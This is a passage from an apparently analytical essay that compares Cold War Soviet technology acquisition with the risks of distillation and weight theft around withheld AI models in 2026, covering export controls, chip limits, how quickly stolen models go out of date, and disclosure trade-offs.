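The comparison is limited because the geographic restrictions explain the disguised addresses better than they explain the distillation. American developers generally forbid all customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. If they opened their services to China, Chinese developers would no longer need proxies to use the models, but distillation would still break the terms of use.

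The June 2026 export controls are a poor test of how collectors respond when access closes. Chinese developers could not lawfully buy Fable 5 before, during or after the ban, and the ban lasted only 18 days. Anthropic also shut out everyone, including any proxies, so nobody could distil the model in that time. A large rise in Chinese developers' requests to other American models during those 18 days would suggest that they switch to whatever is available. The companies probably have these figures but have not published them.

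Withholding a model from everyone has a stronger effect than barring one country, because distillers can't collect outputs from a model that answers no outsiders. A determined collector would then have to steal the weights, recruit an insider, misuse an approved customer's access or do the research independently. The CIA expected tighter export controls to push the Soviet Union towards industrial espionage, and withholding more models could push China the same way. But Chinese developers might also settle for the next-best model on sale, as Soviet buyers sometimes settled for a second supplier.

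The agencies recommended subtly altering the answers that go to suspected distillers, which resembles Weiss's plan to supply Line X with faulty goods and has similar drawbacks. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect in order to detect such countermeasures. An American company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would also sell that customer worse answers.

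### Knowing what to ask for

The VPK could request an American memory tester by name because its engineers knew that the machine existed and what it did. An AI model that its developer keeps entirely secret has some protection from such targeted requests. Collectors who broke in might still find the model, but they could not set out to get it.

Few of the models withheld in 2026 have that protection. Anthropic publishes test results for Mythos 5.2, including a score of 76.3 percent on one cybersecurity test. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen plainly knew about both models and thought they were powerful, but he was describing a threat to China and did not say that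 his ministry wanted to acquire either one.

Developers have good reasons to reveal that a withheld model exists. They need to attract approved users, inform investors and let outsiders judge the risks. But they also alert foreign intelligence services to a possible target. This problem is more acute with the cryptographic findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had to disclose that weaknesses existed so that organisations would move to safer standards, but this meant revealing to foreign intelligence services that there was something worth stealing or looking for. The companies limited the damage by not naming the algorithms.

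Foreign collectors learned less from the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. They learned that OpenAI had a model it considered too unreliable to sell, and within two months the company was selling a newer one. A spy service might still want Astra, but would probably get more use from its successor.

### Published research and independent work

NASA's published reports gave Soviet designers much of what they needed for their shuttle, and AI developers have learned a great deal from one another's papers and freely available models. American companies have become more careful about what they release. In 2023 Google DeepMind told members of Congress that it was rethinking how it published its work because of concerns about China, according to The Washington Times (2024).

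Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close behind. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same month Z.ai released a model that security researchers thought could match the latest American ones at finding software bugs, though it still lagged in other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*.

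This makes stealing Mythos look less necessary for one of the purposes that made it worth withholding. But Z.ai is also one of the companies that the US agencies accused of distillation. They said it had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, so its success does not show that published research was enough. That success probably came from a mixture of open research, its own engineering and American models' answers, and no published evidence shows how much each contributed.

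A lead of six to nine months also limits the value of a theft. Soviet computer designers were often a decade or more behind, so a good stolen design could stay useful to them for years. If Chinese developers can match an American model within a year, stealing it saves them only months. Those months could still matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where a government might use them to find flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

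Estimates of the lead may be wrong in either direction, because they rest on models that outsiders can test, and American and Chinese developers can both withhold models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models that it has not shown anyone. American officials may know as little about such models as they knew about Directorate T in the 1970s.

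### Guarding a few copies

Supercomputers were easier to guard because there were so few of them, and withheld models partly share this advantage. Mythos users send requests to the model over a network and never receive the weights, so Anthropic can approve another hundred organisations without giving any of them a copy.

Developers lose this advantage when they hand over the weights. In February 2023 Meta began letting approved researchers download its LLaMA model. About a week later someone posted the weights online, where a spy service could get them without having to steal them.

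A developer that never releases a model's weights must still keep copies on the computers that run it. A popular model presumably needs many such computers, some of them at cloud companies. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a thief could in principle obtain the withheld abilities by copying the version that serves the public. Limiting Mythos to vetted users prevents misuse by ordinary customers but does not by itself reduce the number of places where the weights are stored. A shelved or purely internal model is easier to confine.

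Supercomputers were also much harder to smuggle than model weights. A smuggler had to get tons of equipment past customs officers, and the missing equipment was easy to notice. Once someone has copied a set of weights and sent the file abroad, the authorities cannot recover it as they did Mueller's computers, and they may never know how many more copies exist.

### Weights need no factory

Soviet and East German engineers could get Western chips and even the plans for them, but often failed to manufacture good copies. This difficulty was probably the West's most reliable protection, because it remained even after a theft.

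Weights offer no such protection, because they are the finished product and a perfect copy costs almost nothing to make. Acquired technology usually took years to reach a Soviet weapon, but a competent team with the right computers could probably get stolen weights working within weeks, even if it had to write some of the software to run them.

The thief would also avoid training, the most expensive part of development. Georgakopoulos (2026) pointed out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing and billions of dollars. Even a country with weak AI researchers could run a stolen model, whereas the less advanced East German industries got little from stolen information.

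It would need advanced chips to do so, and these are the main remaining limit. The United States and its allies restrict their sale to China, and some analysts doubt that China has solved its shortage of computing power. Russia has far fewer advanced chips than China. A stolen model would not help either country make more chips quickly, so controls on chips and chip-making machines still matter after a theft.

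How much a shortage of chips matters depends on what the thief wants to do. Offering a model to hundreds of millions of people or running a large population of AI agents around the clock takes vast numbers of chips, but searching a few important programs for flaws takes far fewer. Anthropic charges $40,000 for a billion Mythos 5.2 tokens, and unless it is selling at a loss, producing them costs it less than that. A foreign intelligence service with older chips would pay more, but hardly enough to deter it. A shortage would therefore stop a thief from using a stolen model widely long before it prevented espionage.

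Stolen weights also go out of date. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent on the cybersecurity test mentioned above, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. The weights do not include the training data or methods used to produce them, so a thief could adapt the model but might struggle to build the next one. The Ryad designers had the same problem when they copied IBM's computers, and they never caught up.

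AI models could partly escape this pattern if they become good enough at AI research. A model that can write software and run experiments is closer to the Bucy panel's idea of keystone equipment than any computer the Soviet Union smuggled, because it could help its new owner develop a successor. The thief would still need chips, and many more of them, since AI research involves training new models.

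Using the cryptographic methods would require even less than using weights. A mathematical method may fit in a short document, and a mathematician who understood it might not need an advanced model. The method could also remain valuable after organisations adopt safer standards, because a new standard does not protect messages that foreign governments have already collected. Faisal reported that the NSA has warned that these governments are already storing encrypted material in the hope of reading it later.

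### Whether a model on open sale would still be a target

Capable models would probably attract spies even if anyone could buy access to them. Soviet requests for technology followed military need more closely than they followed Western restrictions, and a model that finds software flaws is useful to an intelligence service whether or not its developer sells access. The distillation campaigns support this view, since Chinese developers went to great trouble to copy models that were on sale in most of the world.

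Even if a developer sold access openly, an intelligence service would also have reasons to prefer the model's weights to a subscription. A customer's requests pass through the developer's computers, and Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse. No spy service would want an American company to see which foreign networks it was studying. The developer could also refuse the service's requests or close its account at any time.

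Soviet factories that could buy silicon openly had no reason to smuggle it, because they were getting the same material that smugglers later brought them. A customer who pays for a model gets answers but not the weights, which the developer keeps secret whether or not the model is on general sale. Selling access could therefore leave demand for the weights just as strong.

Withholding a model may still increase the risk of theft. Some would-be collectors, especially companies that want a good product rather than a secret weapon, might be satisfied with the model's answers and consider stealing it only if they could not get them. Withholding a model because it is dangerous also signals that it is powerful. Both effects are plausible, but there is no public evidence that either has led to an attempted theft.

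Withholding also has drawbacks that the objection leaves out. After the June 2026 ban, Newsday reported that a group of cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift it, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Anthropic had cut off legitimate users along with everyone else, but this did not change how hard the weights were to steal.

Publishing the weights is the only kind of release that would remove the motive for theft. Nobody needs to steal GPT-oss-20b, whose weights are public. But publishing the weights of a model like Mythos would give every government and criminal group the abilities that Anthropic is trying to restrict.
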